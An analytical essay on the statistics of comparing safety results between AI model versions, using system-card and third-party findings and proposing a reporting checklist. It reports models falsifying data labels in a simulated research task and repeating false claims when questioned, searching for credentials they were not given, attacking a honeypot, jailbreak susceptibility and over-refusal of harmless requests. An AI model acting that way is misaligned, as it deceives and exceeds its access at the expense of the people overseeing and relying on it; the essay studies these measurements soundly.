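The last row is UK AISI's estimate, which may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. These results are directly relevant to the claim that Astra is "better aligned", because the monitor that raised the 34 and 73 severe flags relied on the models' written reasoning. None of them means that Astra hides misconduct in ordinary work.

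The increase in credential-searching flags is easier to miss because OpenAI gives it one short sentence in the card, after a list of the categories that improved, and leaves it out of the overview. A company that lets an agent work on live systems has reason to worry if the agent looks for passwords and access keys it wasn't given. OpenAI may have judged the increase too small for a summary, but the sentence doesn't include its size.

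The summary should also report over-refusal alongside harmful compliance. In the card's appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 models are less likely than older ones to refuse harmless requests. In the same appendix, it cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's high jailbreak scores may reflect "a broader tendency to refuse requests", including legitimate ones. Both statements could be true if Luna refuses harmless requests less often than older models but more often than Astra. Adding a column for refused harmless requests to the jailbreak table would let readers check this.

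Labs could adopt a rule that if any registered endpoint got worse, the summary names it and gives both versions' rates. For Astra's deployment simulation, this sentence would nearly meet the rule: "Astra drew 34 severe flags to Sol's 73 in 54,218 tasks, but it searched for credentials more often, and its reasoning gives our monitor less to go on." OpenAI would only have to add the two rates for credential searching.

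## Could the difference be chance, and when is a model shown to be no worse?

A lab that reports every endpoint on which its new version did worse will sometimes report differences that are due to chance. Credential-searching flags rose with Astra, but they might have risen further or fallen on another sample of tasks. Readers need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. This matters even more when a lab claims a new version is "no worse", because a small test will miss most declines.

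### Prompts, answers and graders

Three things could change if a lab repeated its test: the prompts it collected, the answers the model happened to give, and the grader's verdicts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of a failure rate is the typical size of the error that chance produces, and its square is called the variance. In Miller's framework, the variance is

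(V_prompts + V_answers / K) / n,

where n is the number of prompts and K the number of answers to each. V_prompts measures how much the prompts differ in their chance of causing a failure, and V_answers measures the randomness in a model's answers to the same prompt. More prompts reduce both parts, but more answers per prompt reduce only the second. In Miller's example, where a prompt's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Even unlimited answers would cut it by only two-thirds. An erratic grader adds to the randomness in the second part, while a consistent bias remains however often the lab repeats the test.

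Counting every answer as a separate case can make the interval too narrow when answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. Suppose a lab collects 10 answers to each of 100 prompts and finds 40 failures in 1,000 answers. The simple formula gives a failure rate of 4%, with an interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. But if the 40 failures are 4 prompts failing 10 times each, the lab has learned only that 4 prompts in 100 cause failures, and the interval is about 0.2% to 7.8%, more than three times as wide.

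*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) pools repeated runs in this way. It tested whether AI agents attempt forbidden actions with their tools, including when their text refuses the request. Its jailbreak tests use 42 scenarios, each with two wordings and three runs, so each scenario contributes at least six related answers to each comparison of system prompts. It found 16 of 18 comparisons statistically significant. Many of the differences are large, so most would probably remain significant under a stricter analysis, but borderline ones might not.

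Different prompts can also be related. *How I Aligned Your Model* tests models on many translations and rewordings of the same harmful requests. To calculate its intervals, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole families of prompts at random 2,000 times and recalculates the result each time. Miller gives a formula that does the same job. Let d_i be the new version's failure rate on prompt i minus the old version's, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. The clustered standard error is

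SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_i − d̄) )² ],

where the inner sum covers the prompts in family c and the outer sum covers the families. If every prompt is its own family, this is the ordinary standard error for a paired design.

The correction can be large. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on a maths test of 250 problems in ten languages, and three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. It also describes a check in which researchers compare two sets of answers from the same model, so that any difference they find must be noise.

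A lab could remove the randomness from a model's answers by setting its temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next word. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer to a prompt 30% of the time and a safe one 70% of the time, it will always give the safe answer at temperature zero, and the test will miss the risk.

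### Counting the prompts on which the versions differ

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is the standard way to compare yes-or-no results on the same prompts. It ignores prompts on which both versions failed or both passed. If only the old version failed on b prompts and only the new version failed on c, then

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives it. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that two equally safe versions would differ this much less than 5% of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a more cautious form that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it.

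When the versions differ on only a few prompts, an exact calculation is better. If the versions are equally safe, which one failed each of those prompts is like a coin toss. The invented lab had 25 prompts that only the old version failed and 5 that only the new one failed. If the versions were equally safe, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.0003. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that uses the exact calculation when the versions differ on fewer than 25 prompts.

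The choice of formula can decide whether a borderline result counts as significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models whose accuracy differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The simple formula gives p = 0.049 and the exact calculation gives p = 0.054, so only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level. A lab should fix the formula in advance for the same reason that it fixes its endpoints.

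McNemar's test doesn't measure how much safer the new version is. For that, the lab can calculate a 95% interval for the risk ratio. If the old version failed F_old times and the new one F_new times, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

√[ (b + c) / (F_old × F_new) ].

Multiplying and dividing the risk ratio by e^(1.96 × SE) gives the ends of the interval. The invented lab's ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.73, so its new version cut failures by between 27% and 66%. Without pairing, the range would be 15% to 71%.

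Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. But others can use the paired method only if the lab publishes b and c, or its results on every prompt. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, does this for several pairs of model versions. It matched 719 combinations of task and agent software for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, with four runs of each. On 227 combinations, attacks succeeded at least once against the older model but never against the newer one, and the reverse happened on 7. That gives a χ² of 207, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even allowing for some overlap between the combinations.

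### The 34 and 73 flags again

For Astra's deployment simulation, OpenAI gives each version's number of severe flags but not how many tasks drew a flag for both. Luckily, the conclusion doesn't depend on the missing number:

| Tasks flagged for both | Only Sol flagged | Only Astra flagged | χ² | 95% interval for the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 34 | 14.2 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| 17 | 56 | 17 | 20.8 | 0.33 to 0.65 |
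| 34 | 39 | 0 | 39.0 | 0.36 to 0.60 |

The first row is the least favourable to Astra, and its interval is almost identical to the one we get by treating the two sets of results as independent. Even in that row, two equally safe versions would produce a gap this large only about twice in 10,000 repetitions. "Roughly half as many flags" is a fair summary, although the data are compatible with any reduction from 30% to 69%.

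This assumes that the tasks are unrelated, which may be wrong. Several could come from the same project or from one engineer who tends to give vague instructions. The standard error would have to be 1.9 times as large for the widest interval to reach 1, the value at which the versions are equally safe. Miller found a correction of about that size for translated maths problems, so it is possible, but it seems unlikely when flags are this rare and spread over so many tasks. OpenAI could find out by resampling whole projects.

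The result for GPT-6 Sol, with 42 severe flags against the older model's 66, is more fragile. Its widest interval runs from 0.43 to 0.94, and a standard error only 17% larger would bring the upper end to 1.

These intervals cover luck alone. They don't allow for a monitor that misses more of Astra's misconduct than of Sol's.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 120 prompts

In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o on the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). Landymore's article on the comparison, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, opens with "It's official".

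The numbers are weaker than that. If we treat the two sets of responses as unrelated, the increase is 9 points, with an interval from about −3 to +22. Pairing could narrow it, but the press reports don't give the number of prompts on which the two models' grades differed. The 11 extra failures could have arisen in many ways:

| Prompts graded differently | Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | p, simple formula | p, exact |
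|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 18 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.07 |
| 61 | 36 | 25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The difference is significant by the simple formula only if the two models got different grades on at most 31 prompts, and by the exact calculation only if they did on at most 25. The last row, with 61 such prompts, is roughly what we would expect if the models' failures were unrelated. Models tend to fail on the same prompts, so the true number is probably below 61, but we can't tell from the totals whether it is 31 or fewer.

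The press reports describe a few prompts on which only GPT-5 gave a harmful response. GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note and GPT-5 wrote one. When asked for common methods of self-harm, GPT-4o told the user to get help, while GPT-5 listed six. These examples are alarming, but any comparison of two models on 120 prompts will include some prompts on which only the newer model gives a harmful response and some on which only the older one does.

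The test does show that GPT-5 gave harmful responses to about half of these prompts, and chance can't change that much (the interval is 44% to 61%). The results are also hard to reconcile with a large safety improvement on these prompts, since even the favourable end of the interval for the difference is a reduction of only 3 percentage points in harmful responses.

A second finding showed a much larger difference. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Chance can't explain a 90-point gap. But encouraging users to continue isn't necessarily a safety failure, because it could lead a distressed user towards help or towards more dangerous detail.

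OpenAI's reply was about what the group had tested, not about chance. Landymore quotes its statement to the Guardian that the study "does not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October", which included an updated GPT-5 model, automatic routing to safer models and parental controls. OpenAI also said that the group had used the developer interface, which has fewer safeguards than ChatGPT. Both points are good reasons not to apply the result to ChatGPT after those updates, but they don't count against a claim about the August model without those safeguards.

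Without pairing, the group would have needed about 460 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 9-point difference. With the typical saving from pairing that Kotawala found, about 215 shared prompts would have been enough.

### Falsified data in 17 runs of 10,000

Apollo Research's test of Astra has the opposite problem, with far more runs but apparently only one task. Apollo put the models in a simulated research project on AI welfare. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Sol's rate was about 210 times Astra's (36% against 0.17%), although its count was only about twice as high because it had far fewer runs.

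The 95% interval for that multiple is about 120 to 360, so luck in the sampled answers can't explain the difference. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from Astra's 10,000 runs rather than Sol's 100, because the precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of failures, and Astra had only 17.

But in Miller's formula, K (the number of runs per scenario) is very large here and n (the number of scenarios) is 1. Astra might have learned to leave this sort of data alone and still falsify financial records, and more runs of the same scenario would never reveal that. OpenAI describes five other Apollo environments only as a group, without failure counts for each. The 17 cases also matter in themselves, because Astra answered some follow-up questions by repeating false claims to a human or withholding corrections.

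Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Astra falsified no data in these runs, though we would expect 34 cases at its earlier rate, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. The card gives no control result for Sol, so readers can't tell whether the same explanation would have stopped the old version from falsifying data too.

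### What a zero can support

Zero failures in 20,000 runs don't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The true rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

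| Result | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| No unsafe answers to 75 prompts | 4% |
| No failures in 1,000 runs | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| No falsified labels in 20,000 control runs | 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700 |
| No level-4 flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | 0.0055%, or 1 in 18,000 |

Even the result in the last row would allow about 550 cases of the most serious kind over ten million similar tasks. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a lab would need three million runs without such a case.

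The first row comes from a test of one open model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, and between 5 and 8 unsafe answers to 75 prompts in each of five other languages. Tagalog had 5. If these were translations of the same 75 prompts, an exact McNemar test of English against Tagalog would give a p-value of 0.0625, the chance that five coin tosses all land the same way. That isn't significant at the usual 5% level, and no paired comparison can be under this test unless the versions differ on at least six prompts. The five other languages together had 35 unsafe answers in 375, which is much stronger evidence that English was safer, though it doesn't establish that English was perfectly safe.

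A published rate of zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs. OpenAI reports a zero rate for Astra attacking the honeypot, and readers can work out the minimum number of runs from another result on the same test, that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. Even a single case would round to 0.2% only if there were at least 400 runs, so Astra's true rate of attacking the honeypot is probably below 0.75%. Sol's rate was 55.4%, so the difference on this test is far too large to be due to chance, though OpenAI calls the result "limited evidence about other tasks".

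### "Not significant" and "no worse"

Astra's card reports that the model generally improved on Sol in tests with images, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". Chance could therefore explain the decline, but the versions may still differ in safety, because a test with few prompts can fail to detect even a serious decline.

For instance, the old version might fail on 4 of 200 image prompts and the new one on 8, with 2 failures in common. The exact p-value would be 0.29, far from significant. But the interval for the change would run from −0.8 to +4.8 percentage points, so the failure rate may have more than tripled from 2%. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of biases in LLM judges, has the right wording for such a result. It states that non-significant differences should be read as "no evidence of effect at n=400", not as "no effect".

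To show that a new treatment is no worse, medical researchers use a non-inferiority trial. They choose a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest worsening they would still accept, and claim success only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. With a margin of half a percentage point, a lab could reach any of these conclusions:

| 95% interval for the change in failure rate | Conclusion |
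|---|---|
| −1.2 to −0.3 points | Safer |
| −0.4 to +0.3 | No worse, within the margin |
| −0.6 to +1.4 | Inconclusive |
| +0.1 to +0.4 | Slightly worse, but within the margin |
| +0.7 to +1.9 | Worse by more than the margin |

A lab might describe the third result as "no significant difference". The fourth is possible, though it looks contradictory, because a large enough test can detect a decline too small to matter. A lab that gets this result should still report the decline.

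An equivalence test is stricter because the interval must stay within the margin on both sides. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, used one to compare teaching conditions, each with 530 dialogues. Two conditions differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +6.2. The interval includes zero, so the difference was not significant. But it extends beyond 5 points, so the study couldn't show equivalence within 5 points, although it could within 10.

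### Choosing the margin

In drug trials, the margin usually depends on how much benefit the old drug has shown over a placebo. If the old drug prevents 4 deaths per 100 patients, a new drug that prevents 3 but has fewer side effects might be acceptable. A margin of 4 would allow a drug that does nothing, so researchers choose a margin that preserves a good part of the old drug's benefit.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) applies similar reasoning to compressed coding models, which need less memory but may solve fewer problems. It sets the margin at 3 points, about 16 of 542 tasks, because moving to a larger model gains at least 5.2 points. It reports the same conclusions for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. After a correction for testing four model sizes, one compressed format was clearly no worse at one size (p < 0.001) and narrowly missed the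 5% threshold at two others (p = 0.051).

For safety, the margin should depend on how serious the harm is. A margin of half a percentage point might be tolerable for mildly rude answers, but it would allow Astra's rate of severe flags to rise from 0.063% to 0.563%, about nine times as high. A limit on the risk ratio makes more sense for rare and serious failures.

Having no margin also causes problems. The system in *Enmo Safety* (2026) automatically edits a model's instructions and keeps an edit only if its test results pass. It initially rejected one useful edit because a platform error had deleted a row from the new results, which raised the unsafe rate from 1 in 90 to 1 in 89. It later accepted another edit after the unsafe rate fell from 1.1% to zero, a difference of one answer. With 90 test cases and no allowance for chance, such a system will reject some harmless changes and accept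 some harmful ones.

### How many prompts it takes

The required number of prompts rises quickly as the margin shrinks. If the two versions are equally safe and answer separate sets of prompts, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / M²,

where M is the margin written as a fraction. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing that the new version is no worse if the versions are in fact equally safe. With a failure rate of 2% and a margin of half a point, the formula gives about 12,300 prompts per version.

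If both versions answer the same prompts, the expression in square brackets becomes the share of prompts on which exactly one version fails. The table assumes that each version fails on 2% of prompts, and that half of each version's failures are shared with the other:

| Margin | Prompts per version, unpaired | Shared prompts, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 points | 12,300 | 6,300 |
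| 0.25 points | 49,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 points | 308,000 | 157,000 |

Kotawala found that three of five common sample-size tools and formulas give half the correct number of prompts if the user applies the usual discount for pairing to their output. In one example, the result was 515 prompts when the lab would have needed 1,028.

Rare failures require even larger tests. To show that the next version's rate of severe flags is no more than 25% higher than Astra's, a lab would want about 315 flags from each version, assuming little overlap. At Astra's rate, that would take about 500,000 tasks, roughly nine times the 54,218 that OpenAI simulated. OpenAI's test was large enough to detect that Astra had halved Sol's rate, but it would be too small to rule out a moderate increase in the next version.

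### Small losses over many releases

If a lab's margin lets the failure rate rise by one percentage point at each release, and the lab compares each version only with the one before, five releases could take the rate from 2% to 7% without breaking the lab's rule. Trial researchers call this biocreep, and worry about it when each new drug becomes the comparator for the next.

The worst case is unlikely because a version that was a full point worse would pass a properly designed test only about 2.5% of the time. Smaller losses are more dangerous. With 12,300 prompts per version and a one-point margin, a version that was half a point worse than a 2% baseline would pass about three times in four. Five such losses would raise the failure rate from 2% to 4.5%.

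Safety doesn't reliably improve from one release to the next. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new versions from nine model families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five of the successors and rose in four. With only 40 scenarios, the smallest change that could be statistically significant is six scenarios, all in the same direction, or 15 percentage points. A comparison of this size would therefore miss gradual drift.

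A lab can prevent drift by also testing each new version against a fixed reference, such as the safest version it has released, with one margin for the total loss in safety. It has to retest the reference each time instead of reusing old scores. If the margin is one point and the first update loses 0.6, later updates can lose only 0.4 more in total.

### Planned updates to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, which can also change after release. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

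FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into three parts, in which the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The second part includes the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and the criteria for passing them. The manufacturer shouldn't release a modification that fails those criteria. A lab's non-inferiority margin would be one such criterion, fixed before the new version exists.

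The law also limits drift. Many devices reach the US market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. If that earlier device has changed under a plan, only the version the FDA cleared before those changes can serve as the predicate, so a series of small updates can't lower the standard for the next device. Drift can still happen over a longer chain of devices, because a newly cleared device can become the predicate for another.

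These plans suit narrow changes to a product with a fixed purpose. A manufacturer might use one to retrain its tumour detector on scans from a new machine, but not to turn the detector into a general medical adviser. OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to retraining the detector, while the move from Sol to Astra, which is much better at hacking, is closer to turning it into an adviser. A margin agreed for the old version's tests wouldn't apply to harms that the old version couldn't cause.

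## Which reporting standards should labs adopt?

In the US and Europe, a lab can update a chatbot without agreeing on a plan like this with anyone, and it largely decides for itself how to report its tests. Several groups have published standards that would make these reports more useful. The standards are mainly for tests of a single model, so each covers only part of what readers need to judge a comparison between versions.

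### What existing standards cover

The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose developers consulted 23 experts and cite CONSORT as a precedent. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A lab that follows it names the exact model version, lists the active safeguards, reports the uncertainty and the number of runs, and states whether anyone checked an automated grader against human graders. Like CONSORT, STREAM covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the test.

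Readers of a version comparison need all of these details too. But STREAM is for judging whether a model is dangerous in itself, so it uses human performance as the main baseline and other comparisons as a fallback. A lab could meet every criterion for its new version without stating whether the old one was tested with the same settings and grader.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria on its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

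The three labs left out different information. All three used a version of the same virology test, but Google reported confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores without intervals. A lab that copied the best practice in the three reports would at least partly meet 16 of the 23 criteria. None of the reports met the other seven, which include giving a sample question and stating what result would overturn the lab's conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM, so these figures are a baseline and don't show whether the standard changed anything.

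In one of Reed and colleagues' examples, OpenAI gave o3 and the earlier o1 a single-answer multiple-choice form of the virology test, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. Since a higher score means more knowledge that could be misused, readers of the first result could have concluded that the new version was no more dangerous than the old one. OpenAI did disclose the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only afterwards. But a lab that reports a tie should also state how large a difference its test could have detected.

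The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance for a wider range of tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency published the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It had apparently not published a final version by July, when an international network of governments cited the draft in its own guidance.

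According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's main practices for evaluators are to account for chance variation in both the questions and the answers, consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and qualify their claims. Paired comparisons need the results for each question. However, the draft focuses on models' capabilities, while most claims that a new version is safer are about how it tends to behave.

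Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to add reliability, which includes whether a model behaves the same way when it repeats a task. They found that between early 2024 and late 2025, newly released models became steadily more accurate but only marginally more reliable. A new version can therefore score higher than the old one and still be less predictable. The researchers run each task five times to detect this.

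*Best Practice* (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, deals with version comparisons more directly. The network, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators use the same scoring criteria and graders for every version. Evaluators can keep prompts and settings the same to compare versions under the same conditions, or adapt them to each model to find the most it can do. A lab should state which it did. If it spends a month tuning prompts for the new version and uses default prompts for the old one, part of the difference in results is due to the tuning.

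The network leaves some kinds of test for later, including tests of safeguards, agents and propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). Many of the labs' safety claims come from jailbreak tests and deployment simulations, which fall into these categories.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to spare labs the paperwork, because developers have seldom adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand. Their software gathers published results and flags what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results:

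- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing.
- The typical test had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.
- For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one organisation had reported a result.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results diverged by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

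The last figure is a good reason not to compare a lab's score for its new version with someone else's score for the old one. Some of the missing details may be in documents that the software didn't collect. Even so, when Reuel and colleagues compared reports on the same results, outsiders had provided 16.6% of the basic details and the developers had provided 0.0%.

Researchers also run randomised trials involving AI, but these usually compare groups of people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has 33 guidelines for trials in which some participants get access to an AI system and others don't. Researchers should keep the same model version throughout, for example, and use a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims instead of the usual 5%. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft published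 in November, concerns the same subject. (Uplift is the extra ability that people get from using AI, although OpenAI has also used the word for improvements between model versions.)

A lab could adapt this design by giving the old version to one group and the new version to another. This would be the best way to find out whether the new version helps novices more with dangerous laboratory work, because a person who has done the task with one version would already have practice when trying it with the other. For most other endpoints, a paired design is enough.

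### What the law requires

Labs that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU can show they comply with its AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They must assess serious risks before releasing a new model or significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They report the results to the EU's AI Office.

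The code also requires labs' evaluations to use state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the evaluations must also be reproducible.

A safety comparison between two models can exempt a lab from some of these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, labs publish high-level summaries of their model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Labs also normally need independent outside evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but can do without them if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.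 This proof includes comparable benchmark scores.

In clinical trial terms, a claim that a new model version is no less safe than an earlier one is a non-inferiority claim, so it needs a margin that sets how much worse the new version may be. It also deserves more outside scrutiny than most claims, yet a lab whose claim is accepted may avoid both outside testing and public reporting.

California's SB 53, the best-known state law on the subject, passed in 2025. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same year.

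California's SB 53 does little to regulate most comparisons between model versions. It defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so a misleading figure about self-harm or privacy would usually fall outside its ban on misleading statements. It also doesn't require labs to report the old version's results. METR (2025) offers labs a template for a safety framework that draws on both SB 53 and the EU code and includes a section on similarly safe or safer models.

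The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics when it announced in August 2026 that the framework was final. Such tests may help officials, but customers can't check a lab's claim against a standard that isn't public.

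### A checklist for version comparisons

No standards body has issued a checklist for version comparisons. The twelve items below are a proposal that adapts trial rules to them. A lab could meet the first eight on its own at its next release:

| Item | Trial source | What the invented lab would write | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both failure rates, with counts | CONSORT: results in each arm, absolute and relative effects | "Failures fell from 40 to 20 in 1,000 prompts: 2 points, or 50%." | Almost none |
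| 2. Uncertainty, with paired results | CONSORT: precision | "The 95% interval is 0.9 to 3.1 points. Only the old version failed on 25 prompts, and only the new one on 5." | Minutes, or hours if prompts are related |
| 3. Exact configurations | CONSORT: treatment and comparator. CONSORT-AI: version | "We ran the July build of the old version again this month, with the same system prompt, effort and filters as the new one." | Running the old version again |
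| 4. Prompt selection rule | CONSORT: eligibility criteria | "We sampled conversations by topic, without looking at either version's answers." | One sentence, or a new prompt set if the old one was biased |
| 5. Count of test cases at each stage | CONSORT: flow diagram | "We assembled 1,150 prompts, removed 150 as duplicates or faulty, and graded 1,000 for each version." | Keeping logs |
| 6. Grader and blinding | CONSORT: who was blinded, and how | "One judge graded both sets, shuffled and without names. People regraded 300 answers from each version." | Staff time |
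| 7. Test awareness in each version | None; blinding of patients is closest | "The old version mentioned a test in 3% of runs and the new one in 8%." | One more automated search |
| 8. Everything that got worse, and every changed test | CONSORT: all harms, changes to outcomes | "Refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.0% to 3.6%. We retired one test and give its last results." | Bad publicity |

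The main expense is staff time for the sixth item. At three minutes per answer, regrading 600 answers by hand takes 30 hours, less than one working week. Regrading answers about virology would cost more because experts have to read them. For the second item, NIST has published a method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than the simple formulas, and illustrated it with results from 22 models.

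OpenAI's account of Astra's deployment simulation nearly meets this minimum. It mainly lacks the number of tasks on which both versions received a severe flag, the monitor's error rates for each version, and the figures for credential searching. Google's recent Flash model cards fall further short of it because they omit both versions' failure rates. Google must have those rates, since it used them to calculate the changes it published.

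The other four items depend on someone outside the lab:

| Item | Trial source | What the invented lab would write | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Registered plan | CONSORT and SPIRIT: registration and protocol | "We lodged our primary endpoint, analysis and margin on 2 March, before the new version's first run." | Days of planning, and a registry that someone checks |
| 10. Sealed prompts | None | "An outside body ran both versions on 1,000 prompts that we have never seen." | Writing, guarding and replacing prompts |
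| 11. Independent grading | Independent outcome committees | "Outside graders, whom we didn't choose, judged 500 answers from each version blind." | Fees and secure access |
| 12. Outside replication | Repeat trials by other researchers | "A second team repeated the comparison on fresh prompts and found a reduction of 1.6 points." | Weeks of work, with the old version kept available |

Registration is the obvious first standard to adopt because it takes the least effort and doesn't require a lab to share its models. PREP-Eval already provides a format for the registered plan. Sealed prompts do the most to prevent labs from training models on the test. Independent grading is most valuable for endpoints that need judgement, such as whether a reply to a distressed user was acceptable. It would add little to a test in which software can check whether a file was deleted.

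### Objections from the labs' side

Labs could object that a full report would reveal trade secrets. Most of the first eight items are counts, which reveal little about how a lab built its model. System prompts and safeguards are more sensitive, but a lab can describe how they differ between the versions and leave the full text with an outsider. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why.

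The eighth item, which asks labs to list everything that got worse, creates a harder commercial problem. The first lab to do this gives its rivals material for their advertising, while a lab that stays quiet looks safer. Researchers who submit a trial to a journal don't have this problem because their competitors must follow the same rules. Any lab could start reporting its regressions now, but the practice is more likely to last if several labs adopt it together.

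When prompts are too dangerous to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that the lab give the sensitive details to an independent third party and include that party's statement in its report. Readers then have to trust someone who may depend on the lab for access to its next model. Labs can often publish more than they do. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues argue that one sample question, with parts removed if necessary, would have made this clear without spoiling the test.

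Release schedules are a more practical obstacle. Labs write their reports under commercial pressure, and Apollo Research had only three days with Astra. *STREAM (ChemBio)* comes with a three-page template, partly because a clear list saves time when several teams contribute to one report. The first eight items mostly cover what a lab already knows when it finishes testing. Independent grading and replication take longer, so a lab could release the model with the short report and name a date for the rest. But many customers will have switched to the new model by then, and a correction rarely gets as much attention as a launch.

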